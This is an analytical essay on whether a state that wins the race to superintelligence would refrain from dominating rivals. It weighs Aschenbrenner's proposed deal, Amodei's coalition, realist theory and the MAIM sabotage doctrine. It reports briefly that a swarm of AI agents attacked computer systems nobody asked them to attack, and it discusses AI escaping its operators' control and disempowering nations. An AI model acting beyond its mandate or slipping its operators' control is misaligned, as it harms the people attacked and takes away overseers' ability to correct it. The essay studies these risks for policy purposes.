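# Whether a state that controls superintelligence would use it with restraint

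## The claim and the assumptions behind it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several American companies say they are trying to, and many people in government and the AI industry expect that the first country to have it could dominate all the others. A common recommendation is therefore that the United States, leading a group of democracies, should build it first. This recommendation assumes that the winner would use its position responsibly and leave other countries alone.

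The best-known version of this belief is a plan for a deal. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that once an American victory is certain, Washington should promise China and other adversaries noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety rules. Other versions are softer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and get favourable terms from authoritarian states. The paper rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, wants the United States to build a lead and then use it to improve safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*.

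The argument for racing depends on some belief that the winner would use superintelligence with restraint. People in other countries have little reason to hope for an American victory if the United States would then subdue them, and a rival government that expects to be subdued has a reason to attack first, which is bad for Americans too. Yet the belief usually goes unexamined. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, splits the case for racing into four theses, one of which is that it would be good for the United States to win such power, and observes that most discussion treats everything except the race itself as background. The same reasoning applies to other countries. A Chinese official could promise that China would show restraint if it won, and an American would want to know the same things before believing it.

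### Advantage and restraint

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is a higher bar, and it might follow AGI quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. In US government documents, however, the term may now mean nothing more than ordinary AI. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

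Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his definition, which Mateusz quotes, an actor has this advantage when its lead, in technology and otherwise, is big enough to bring it "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a later definition that adds duration: the state can get its preferred outcomes by every lever of power and can "sustain that position indefinitely". Together, these definitions describe a state with enough power to get its way against all rivals combined, and to keep that position. This requires far more than being much stronger than one's rivals. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz counts all three wars as failures.

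Patell and Guest define restraint narrowly, as a decision by the United States not to threaten the survival of its adversaries, even if it came to possess AI that would let it do so easily. They call making such threats "trampling". Declining to build superintelligence, or deliberately keeping rivals level, does not count as restraint under this definition. A restrained hegemon could still bully its neighbours over trade, bases or borders, so long as they survived as states.

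Restraint means not threatening the survival or self-rule of other states, even when doing so would be easy. Self-rule is included because a country can survive while taking orders from abroad. The deal itself is an awkward case under this definition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that a winner could use its advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force, and a rival that agrees to nonproliferation under those conditions has little choice. A state that must permanently give up the technology on which military power depends, and presumably admit foreign inspectors, has lost some self-rule. Advocates would compare this with the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, which most countries live with, but the comparison may not hold when only one country keeps the technology.

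A wider sense of restraint covers the state's own citizens as well. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has this in mind when he rules out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Foreigners have a stake in this too, because a ruler whom no one at home can check is hard to hold to a promise made abroad. Unqualified, though, the word concerns other states. (American foreign-policy debates also use "restraint" for a grand strategy of doing less abroad, which is the sense in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. A state could follow that strategy for decades and still trample one rival, or keep bases everywhere and trample nobody.)

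### Six things that have to be true

For the claim to come out right, all of the following must hold:

1. The advantage is real: superintelligence gives the state that has it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The state controls the system.
3. Accountable people control what the state does with it.
4. Those people choose restraint.
5. The choice lasts through later leaders.
6. Other states can know this in time for it to affect what they do.

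The usual reason for expecting a decisive advantage is a feedback loop. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US policy institute IAPS, describes how a small lead could widen rapidly once one side automates AI research. The leader could then interfere with rival programmes and turn its lead into economic, industrial and finally military superiority. Patell and Guest take the possibility seriously but think it far from clear that such an advantage is achievable, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear.

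A state could lose control of the system, meaning that the AI acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Harris and Harris (2025) think America must be the country that builds superintelligence, but they concede in *America's Superintelligence Project* that there are reasons to believe nobody could control it in any meaningful way. Milder failures have already happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

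Accountability is a separate matter, because a machine that obeys perfectly will obey whoever controls it. Harris and Harris want mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. According to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, President Trump said in September 2026 that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. The people in charge also might not choose restraint. Even Aschenbrenner writes of a "terrible temptation" to use the power.

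A decisive advantage by definition doesn't run out, so the state's restraint would have to last indefinitely. If each new government has a 95% chance of keeping the policy it inherits, the chance that none has broken it is about 60% after ten changes of government and about 28% after twenty-five. Patell and Guest call the underlying difficulty the type shift problem: officials are replaced, and those who stay may change their minds, perhaps because of the power itself. They think the problem is partly solved if rivals expect to catch up eventually, because the rivals then need the restraint to last only until they do.

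The last requirement would matter even if the state were certain to behave well, because rivals may attack a harmless state that cannot show it is harmless. Chinese state media currently do not trust American intentions. When Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, the *Global Times* described the proposal as a way to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

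Someone who is fairly confident in each of the six assumptions may still have little reason to be confident that all of them hold. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80% each, it is about 26%. To be 90% sure of all six, someone would have to be about 98% sure of each one.

These figures are only an illustration, because the steps are not independent. Six steps at 90% each would give 90% overall if they always held or failed together, and 40% if no two ever failed together. Multiplying is exactly right when each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones hold, but few people could honestly supply those figures. Some steps are likely to work against each other, and others to support each other. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National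 Security* argues that losing control of a system would be terrible precisely because it acts on its own and outmatches national militaries. A larger advantage also makes restraint less likely, since it removes most of the penalties that normally deter aggression. Secrecy may protect a lead from spies while making the project harder for a legislature to oversee and for foreigners to trust. On the other hand, courts and a legislature strong enough to check a president would improve accountability, make restraint more likely and help it last.

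The product also leaves out how bad each failure would be. If superintelligence confers no decisive advantage, there is no dominance to abuse, and the world keeps something like its present balance, perhaps after a ruinous arms race. If the state loses control of the system, the AI could disempower both the United States and China, as IAPS notes. An advocate of racing can fairly reply that 53% is acceptable if a rival's odds are worse. But Mateusz also compares racing with strategies in which the United States does not start a race, so a Chinese victory is not the only alternative.

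### Promises without a world government

No government stands above states to enforce treaties, so a state that breaks one faces only what other states are able and willing to do about it. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning the lack of a ruler rather than chaos. Rendall and colleagues point out that a decisive advantage could turn anarchy into hierarchy, with the winner on top. Other states could then do very little if the winner broke a promise.

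Under anarchy, what one state does for its own safety often makes others less safe. If it buys missiles to deter an attack, a neighbour cannot be sure that they are only for deterrence and buys some too. Both end up poorer and no more secure. This is the security dilemma, and it can arise between states that only want to be left alone. AI probably makes it worse. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count planes and missiles but have no comparable way to count AI, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if it becomes convinced that the United States is.

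A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to one that seems imminent. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war over AI: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The prospect is serious enough that Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research institute RAND, proposes mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

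A rising state's promise to behave fails to reassure others because the state will later gain by breaking it. This is called the commitment problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies it to the race for superintelligence between the United States and China. Before either has won, both could gain from a binding agreement that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits, because each would rather be sure of 20% of the world's power and resources than have a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

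A simple example shows how this can end in war. Two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100. In a war, each would have an even chance of taking everything and would lose 20 in the fighting, so fighting now is worth 30 on average to each. One of them will soon be strong enough to take everything without loss. If it could bind itself to leave 40 for the other, both would prefer peace, since 60 and 40 are better than 30 and 30. But once it is stronger, it will gain by taking the 40 too. The other state can foresee this, so it fights now for 30 rather than wait and get nothing. Better information would not prevent the war, because neither state is mistaken about anything.

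Uncertainty might give the weaker state a reason to wait. If it is sure that the other state will pull ahead, it will wait only if it puts the chance of restraint (being left its 40) above 75%. If it thinks the shift is at most 50% likely, and expects an equal split otherwise, a chance of restraint above 25% is enough. Patell and Guest make the same point about real governments, which cannot be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use that advantage to trample them. Modest reassurance may therefore be enough to prevent an attack, and much of their paper is about which costly signals could provide it.

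### Who holds frontier AI, and how a state could take it

In late 2026 companies, not governments, hold the most advanced AI. They own or control the large data centres, train the models and know best how to use them, as Amodei says of his own industry in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Alberto judges that two American firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. Chinese companies are some months behind. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American systems led by at least several months. Mint's *America versus China* cites a Mozilla report that estimates a 4.4-month gap between the top American proprietary models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. Anthropic has an interest in its estimate because it competes with the Chinese firms and wants tighter limits on their access to chips, but the two figures are roughly consistent.

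The mildest way for a state to gain control is to buy it. It can pay to use the AI systems, as the Pentagon has begun to do with awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, or it can buy shares. The US government now holds stakes in 40 companies, which Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, regards as bids for control rather than rescues. But a stake doesn't automatically bring control. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and got no seat on the board. Asked about doing something similar with OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might", CoinGape reports.

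Under regulation, the companies keep their property and the government decides what they may build, release or sell. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, but it has no licensing system for frontier models and no legal power to halt a dangerous one in advance. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls on Congress to fill that gap. Six AI and chip companies signed commitments at the White House on September 29, 2026, but these were voluntary.

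Requisition is forced purchase. Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government can take almost any kind of private property, including corporate stock, if it pays just compensation. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) starts with the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each, which the government can take over for $200 million. The corresponding figure for Anthropic is $1.4 trillion, the valuation at which it hopes to go public, though Porcaro thinks the government might be able to pay far less. Even if the government took all the shares, the company's researchers could resign and take much of its know-how with them.

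A national project would go furthest toward state control. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than a hundred specialists about how such a project could work. They consider options ranging from contracts with the existing labs to nationalisation.

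China's government may not need any of these routes. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as already under the Communist Party's jurisdiction and control. Those labs' aims are less certain. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

Rivals may treat a company's AI as the state's even before a formal takeover. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

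## The case that a leading state would hold back

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is still the most complete account of how an American victory could leave other countries alone. His argument starts from the claim that nobody will agree to stop developing superintelligence. He expects it to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, which would let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. A treaty against building it would be unstable, he argues, because a country that cheated for a few months might gain permanent superiority, and every signatory would know this. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were more stable because they left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. Since someone will build superintelligence first, he wants it to be an alliance of democracies led by the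 United States.

The plan needs a long lead. Aschenbrenner thinks that if China were only two months behind, the United States would almost certainly race through the most dangerous period without stopping to check its systems. With a lead of about two years, it could delay for six months at a critical moment to work on safety, or give a large share of its computing power to alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and still be ahead.

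In Aschenbrenner's account, the deal comes once the United States is clearly going to win. Rivals will know that they have lost and have no better option than to negotiate, and Washington will want to avoid a standoff or a last desperate attack on its AI projects. The next chapter, *The Project*, sets out the terms. The United States would share the benefits of superintelligence and commit not to use it offensively against the countries that sign, including dictatorships. Those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules and limits on AI with military uses. His model is the nuclear bargain of the 1950s and 1960s, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power and agreed not to build bombs.

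No rival would be strong enough to make the winner keep its side of the deal, so Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the American constitution to restrain it. He wants the government to run the project because laws, courts and customs, such as generals refusing illegal orders, have restrained it for more than two centuries, even after it acquired nuclear weapons. He would involve Congress and perhaps have the Senate confirm the project's leading officials. He also sees allies as a check, on the model of the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone else unless both consented. That precedent is not very reassuring, since Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

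Aschenbrenner also writes that he believes in freedom because he does not know what the right values are, and would rather trust in experiment, competition and the correction of mistakes. A democracy that shared this view would have some reason to let other societies go their own way. But he does not predict that the winner will share it. He writes that it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power", and he dearly hopes that Americans can rely instead on the wisdom of the Framers of the Constitution. He also allows that China's Communist Party might "behave responsibly on the international stage" if it won. He is not certain about either country, but he thinks the odds are much better with the United States, and the rest of his plan depends on that judgement.

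### Why would a rival wait for the deal?

China would get the offer only when the United States no longer needed its agreement. This is the commitment problem, and Aschenbrenner's answer addresses only part of it. Suppose the United States is sure by January that it will win, but cannot safely disarm China until the following January. Washington would have a selfish reason to offer good terms only during that year, while China could still do terrible damage. By the end of it, China would also have given up its own superintelligence project, its only chance of regaining leverage. The nuclear bargain did not have this weakness, because five states had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the Soviet Union could deter the United States.

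Rendall and colleagues doubt that events would get as far as an offer. They point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. He also seems to assume that the United States could then either frighten China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. Aschenbrenner partly agrees with them about the danger of war. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes early on, and a limited period in which countries would want to disable each other's computing clusters before one of them gained a permanent lead. China might still wait because it didn't believe in superintelligence or feared nuclear war. But neither reason has anything to do with American restraint, and one alarming intelligence report could change China's mind about superintelligence.

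The deal would also leave China permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will refuse any agreement to slow AI down on those terms, and they want Washington to press for a mutual one. Aschenbrenner could reply that a country that has already lost must take what it can get. That is true only if the country is sure it has lost, and a government in that position has good reason to hope that its spies or scientists will help it catch up.

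Rendall and colleagues also question whether Washington would use a lead for safety at all. A two-year lead would not improve safety if the United States spent it getting further ahead. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", they write, but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. In early 2025 its Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff.

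Nobody has such a lead yet. In May 2026, Anthropic thought the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if it tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The present lead is only a few months, so a six-month delay for safety would probably erase it.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but his coalition would start making offers earlier. Democracies would secure their supply of chips, keep chips from their adversaries and use AI to build military superiority. Meanwhile they would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries that supported the coalition, until even its enemies did better by joining than by competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand.

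If the coalition starts early, hesitant countries can watch how it treats earlier members. That treatment is only weak evidence of how it would behave later, because a coalition that still needs members has good reason to treat them well. Amodei's offer would also give the Chinese government less than Aschenbrenner's would. Aschenbrenner promises noninterference, while Amodei's coalition would promote democracy. Amodei also imagined AI that could help dissidents organise in ways dictators could not block. A Communist Party official could reasonably read that as a plan to end the Party's rule.

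Since then Amodei has written more about the danger posed by the winners themselves. In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed with a co-author, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but he also worried about abuses by democracies. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his call for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", and Quartz reports that he found it "deeply unclear" whether existing political systems were mature enough to wield such power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If institutions are that slow, it is harder to expect courts and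 Congress to restrain a government whose power is growing by the month.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the talks with China would move through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

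Amodei's plan would still keep the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that he would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could overtake them. A lead of a few months is too short to allow a delay of a year or two, which may be why he also asks for tighter chip controls. He sounds more relaxed in a follow-up essay, where he argues that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

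The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Its columnist uses a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI and how sure the players are that there is a prize. Both players may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will not. In the case that the columnist thinks Amodei has in mind, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. A greater fear of catastrophe changes the laggard's behaviour in the model, but cutting off its chips does not have that effect. Yet by the columnist's count, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing.

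Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country might have the best models but trail in robotics, or lose its lead within a month. Drones need minerals, factories and trained engineers, however good their software is. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control but assuming that China's AI would obey the state. This charge is unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and he fears military domination only if the projects avoid those risks.

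The rest of Bauschard's objection is harder to answer, but it applies to both countries. If a lead in AI models would not let China dominate the world, it would not let the United States do so either, and an American government would have much less to hold back from. Amodei's argument depends on a Chinese lead being very dangerous and an American one being fairly safe, and that difference has to come from the character of the two governments. But *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the Party's use of AI. By the same reasoning, democracy at home does not automatically protect foreigners.

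### Why a strong state might tie its own hands

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a democracy might hold back abroad out of self-interest. In *After Victory* (2001) he studied what leading states did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war can dominate weaker states, withdraw, or bargain with them. If it bargains, it sets up institutions that give them a say and limit what it can do to them, and in return they cooperate willingly. The winner accepts these limits because forcing everyone to obey takes a lot of resources, and because it does not expect to stay so strong. Institutions that it founds at the height of its power may go on serving its interests after it declines.

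Democracies find such bargains easier to make, in Ikenberry's view, because foreigners can follow their debates, lobby their officials and see a change of policy coming. The United States after 1945 is his best example. It tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and to much of the non-communist world through the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. (These institutions survived the Soviet collapse in 1991, but they did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003.)

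Superintelligence could remove both of the winner's reasons for restraint. A leading state gains by binding itself when ruling by force is harder to sustain than the trade concessions and lost freedom of action that come with winning consent. AI-controlled drones and surveillance could make force the easier option. A state with a decisive strategic advantage also has no decline to plan for. Ikenberry's theory therefore works best for a state whose lead is large but temporary, or one that cannot tell whether its lead will last. A government that is unsure would be wise to bind itself early, while other countries still have something to offer in exchange.

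Wealth could also make restraint easier. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might produce so much growth that scarcity largely disappears as a source of conflict. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. At 30%, an economy becomes nearly 14 times as large in ten years, and the United States, which now accounts for about a quarter of world output, would produce more than three times what the whole world does today. Conquering China would add little to that. But a very rich country may still fear that its rival will build a superintelligence, and countries go to war out of fear as well as greed. Advocates of the deal can answer that if the rival gave up its programme and let inspectors confirm it, much of the reason to fear it would be gone.

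### The argument for a benevolent monopoly

If attack turns out to be much easier than defence, the safest outcome might be for only one state to hold superintelligence, even a state of doubtful character. Aschenbrenner imagines mosquito-sized drones carrying poison, and new bioweapons cheap enough for terrorists. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that if some technology made mass destruction easy enough, civilisation might survive only with extremely effective policing and strong global governance. If each state with superintelligence had a 1% chance each year of causing a global catastrophe, by malice or accident, the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty years would be about 87% with ten such states acting independently, compared with about 18% with one.

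In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner compares this to the way governments came to hold the biggest weapons within their countries, so that people could settle disputes in court instead of fighting. He rightly calls that an enormous achievement. But American citizens can vote against their government and sue it, while a Chinese citizen living under an American monopoly could not vote in American elections. The calculation also assumes that a sole holder is no more dangerous than each of the ten, even though no equal would deter it. If a sole holder had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over twenty years would be about 64%.

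Attack may not be easier than defence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. They also cite writers who want to develop AI in forms that favour defenders. A monopoly could also be international rather than national. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and some people now want a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research.

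### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The American government has talked much more about winning than about what it would do afterwards. In *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the Trump administration described a race for "global dominance" in AI, and Trump's introduction called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Much of the plan concerns building data centres, exporting American AI to allies and setting technical standards, so "dominance" here means something closer to market leadership than to conquest. Trump also uses "energy dominance" to mean producing and exporting a great deal of fuel. But the administration also expects military benefits from AI, and the plan contains no promise to rivals like the one in Aschenbrenner's deal.

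Trump put it more starkly in September 2026, when he rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. The New Indian Express argues that such statements make agreement less likely, because in the Leuven model a bigger advantage for the winner leaves fewer situations in which a deal is rational for both sides. A Chinese official who believed these statements would conclude that coming second means losing everything, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wants rivals to think. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tried to appeal to Trump's ambition by suggesting that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto.

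China's leaders have promised restraint for decades. In 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations General Assembly that if China ever became a superpower and began to "play the tyrant in the world", other peoples should work with the Chinese people to overthrow it. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would "never seek hegemony", whatever stage of development it reached. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed using the technology to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China also aims to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, under a development plan it published in 2017.

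Chinese state newspapers criticized Amodei in similar terms. The *Global Times* called his September essay a Cold War playbook, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). *China Daily* objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", and asked the two countries to cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The foreign ministry wanted an "open, inclusive" approach, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*.

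China has given up little by making these promises, because it is behind in AI, and a country that is behind benefits from any rule against dominance. Beijing also decides for itself what the promises cover. It regards Taiwan as part of China, so it could seize the island and deny that it had expanded. Deng's version is unusual because it comes with a penalty, but other countries would not be strong enough to impose it on a China with a decisive strategic advantage.

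## The case that no state should be trusted to hold back

Realists in international relations hold that a state's behaviour depends mostly on its strength relative to other states, and much less on its ideology or leaders. They would therefore give little weight to promises from either China or the United States. If they are right, Amodei's contrast between a dangerous Chinese lead and a fairly safe American one doesn't mean much.

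Kenneth Waltz set out the modern version of the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states with no government above them look after their own security and try to balance against any state that is becoming too strong. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a rival's good intentions offer little comfort, because foreign officials cannot see into a leader's mind and intentions can change. Officials can count missiles, so a careful government judges a rival by its capabilities.

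Realists disagree about what a strong state does with its strength. Defensive realists such as Waltz think that states mainly want to be safe, and that seeking too much power usually backfires because other states unite in response. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer think that the safest state is the one nobody can threaten, so a state would be foolish to pass up a chance of dominance merely because it already felt secure. On the offensive view, the winner of a race to superintelligence would make its position permanent. Defensive realism is harder to apply. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not need to worry about other states uniting, but it would also be safer than any state in history and would gain little security by attacking them. A rival's AI programme might be the only thing it still feared, and that could be reason enough to stop every such programme by force.

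Waltz doubted that powerful states would act with moderation. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he wrote that weaker states would worry about a dominant power's future behaviour even if it was showing restraint at the time, and he recalled the American founders' warnings about power without checks and balances. Aschenbrenner cites the same founders as a reason to trust the United States.

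Realism is better at explaining why other states worry than at showing that their worry is justified. In 1993 Waltz expected the Soviet Union's collapse to lead Germany and Japan to become great powers again, probably with nuclear weapons. Thirty years later both were still American allies without nuclear weapons, so their governments evidently cared about who held power as well as how much they held. Realists can reply that this is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the countries with the most to fear from the United States never had to rely on its goodwill. Russia and China had nuclear weapons throughout those years.

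### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that if one state races towards superintelligence and loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may be able to track every nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile, and its rivals will survive only as long as it lets them. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project early, whatever the state says it will do afterwards.

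Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They model it on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tries to build superintelligence alone can expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. The rivals would start with espionage. Next, hackers or disloyal employees might corrupt the training data or quietly degrade a training run, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. This kind of sabotage would be hard to detect because training runs are unpredictable anyway. If it failed, the attackers could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against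 targets unrelated to AI.

A state could try to bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and insiders could still get in. They therefore think that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, though they want governments to make it more stable. They propose that governments tell each other which acts would bring which responses, put data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Each side could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Under MAIM, states don't have to trust each other to show restraint, because none gets far enough ahead for its restraint to matter.

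The threat of sabotage may not work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists four conditions for success: clear red lines that rivals can monitor, the ability to carry out the sabotage, the will to do it, and an opponent who responds to costs and benefits as expected. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think the threat fails to meet several of these conditions. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It is also hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI good enough to justify starting a war, partly because progress has no obvious point at which to attack. For example, the United States could keep adding computing power a little at a time, and China might never find the right moment to object.

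IAPS gives two answers to the problem of red lines. The first is that even vague threats can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably send more jets if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. The second is that a state can reveal its limits gradually, by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate before larger ones. These answers are reasonable for cyberattacks, but they do less to make threats of missile strikes on a nuclear power believable.

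Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS analysis, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it attacked, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. These estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works and about a 17% chance that China attacks but the United States does not back down. In the second case, American companies might only move their training to better-protected buildings, but there might also be a nuclear war.

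Delaney's second estimate depends partly on his view that China would not trust an American promise to respect its sovereignty. But he also mentions a reason for hope that does not involve promises. Even with a decisive advantage, the United States might find that subduing China was not worth the losses, because doing so would divert resources from a booming economy, sacrifice trade and perhaps expose American cities to a few surviving warheads. A realist could accept this argument because it does not rely on American character. It would fail if the United States became strong enough to subdue China with almost no losses.

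Delaney also notes that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the very best cybersecurity for AI companies, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and sabotage them without using missiles. But weaker security would also help a rival steal the models. Karl Mueller, one of Mazarr's co-authors, has since proposed a different approach with David Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down.

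### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. In their account, a government would be most inclined to attack if it feared the coming change in the balance of power, believed conflict with the rival was coming anyway, and expected an attack to work without severe consequences. Few governments are likely to hold all of these views, especially when the rival has nuclear weapons.

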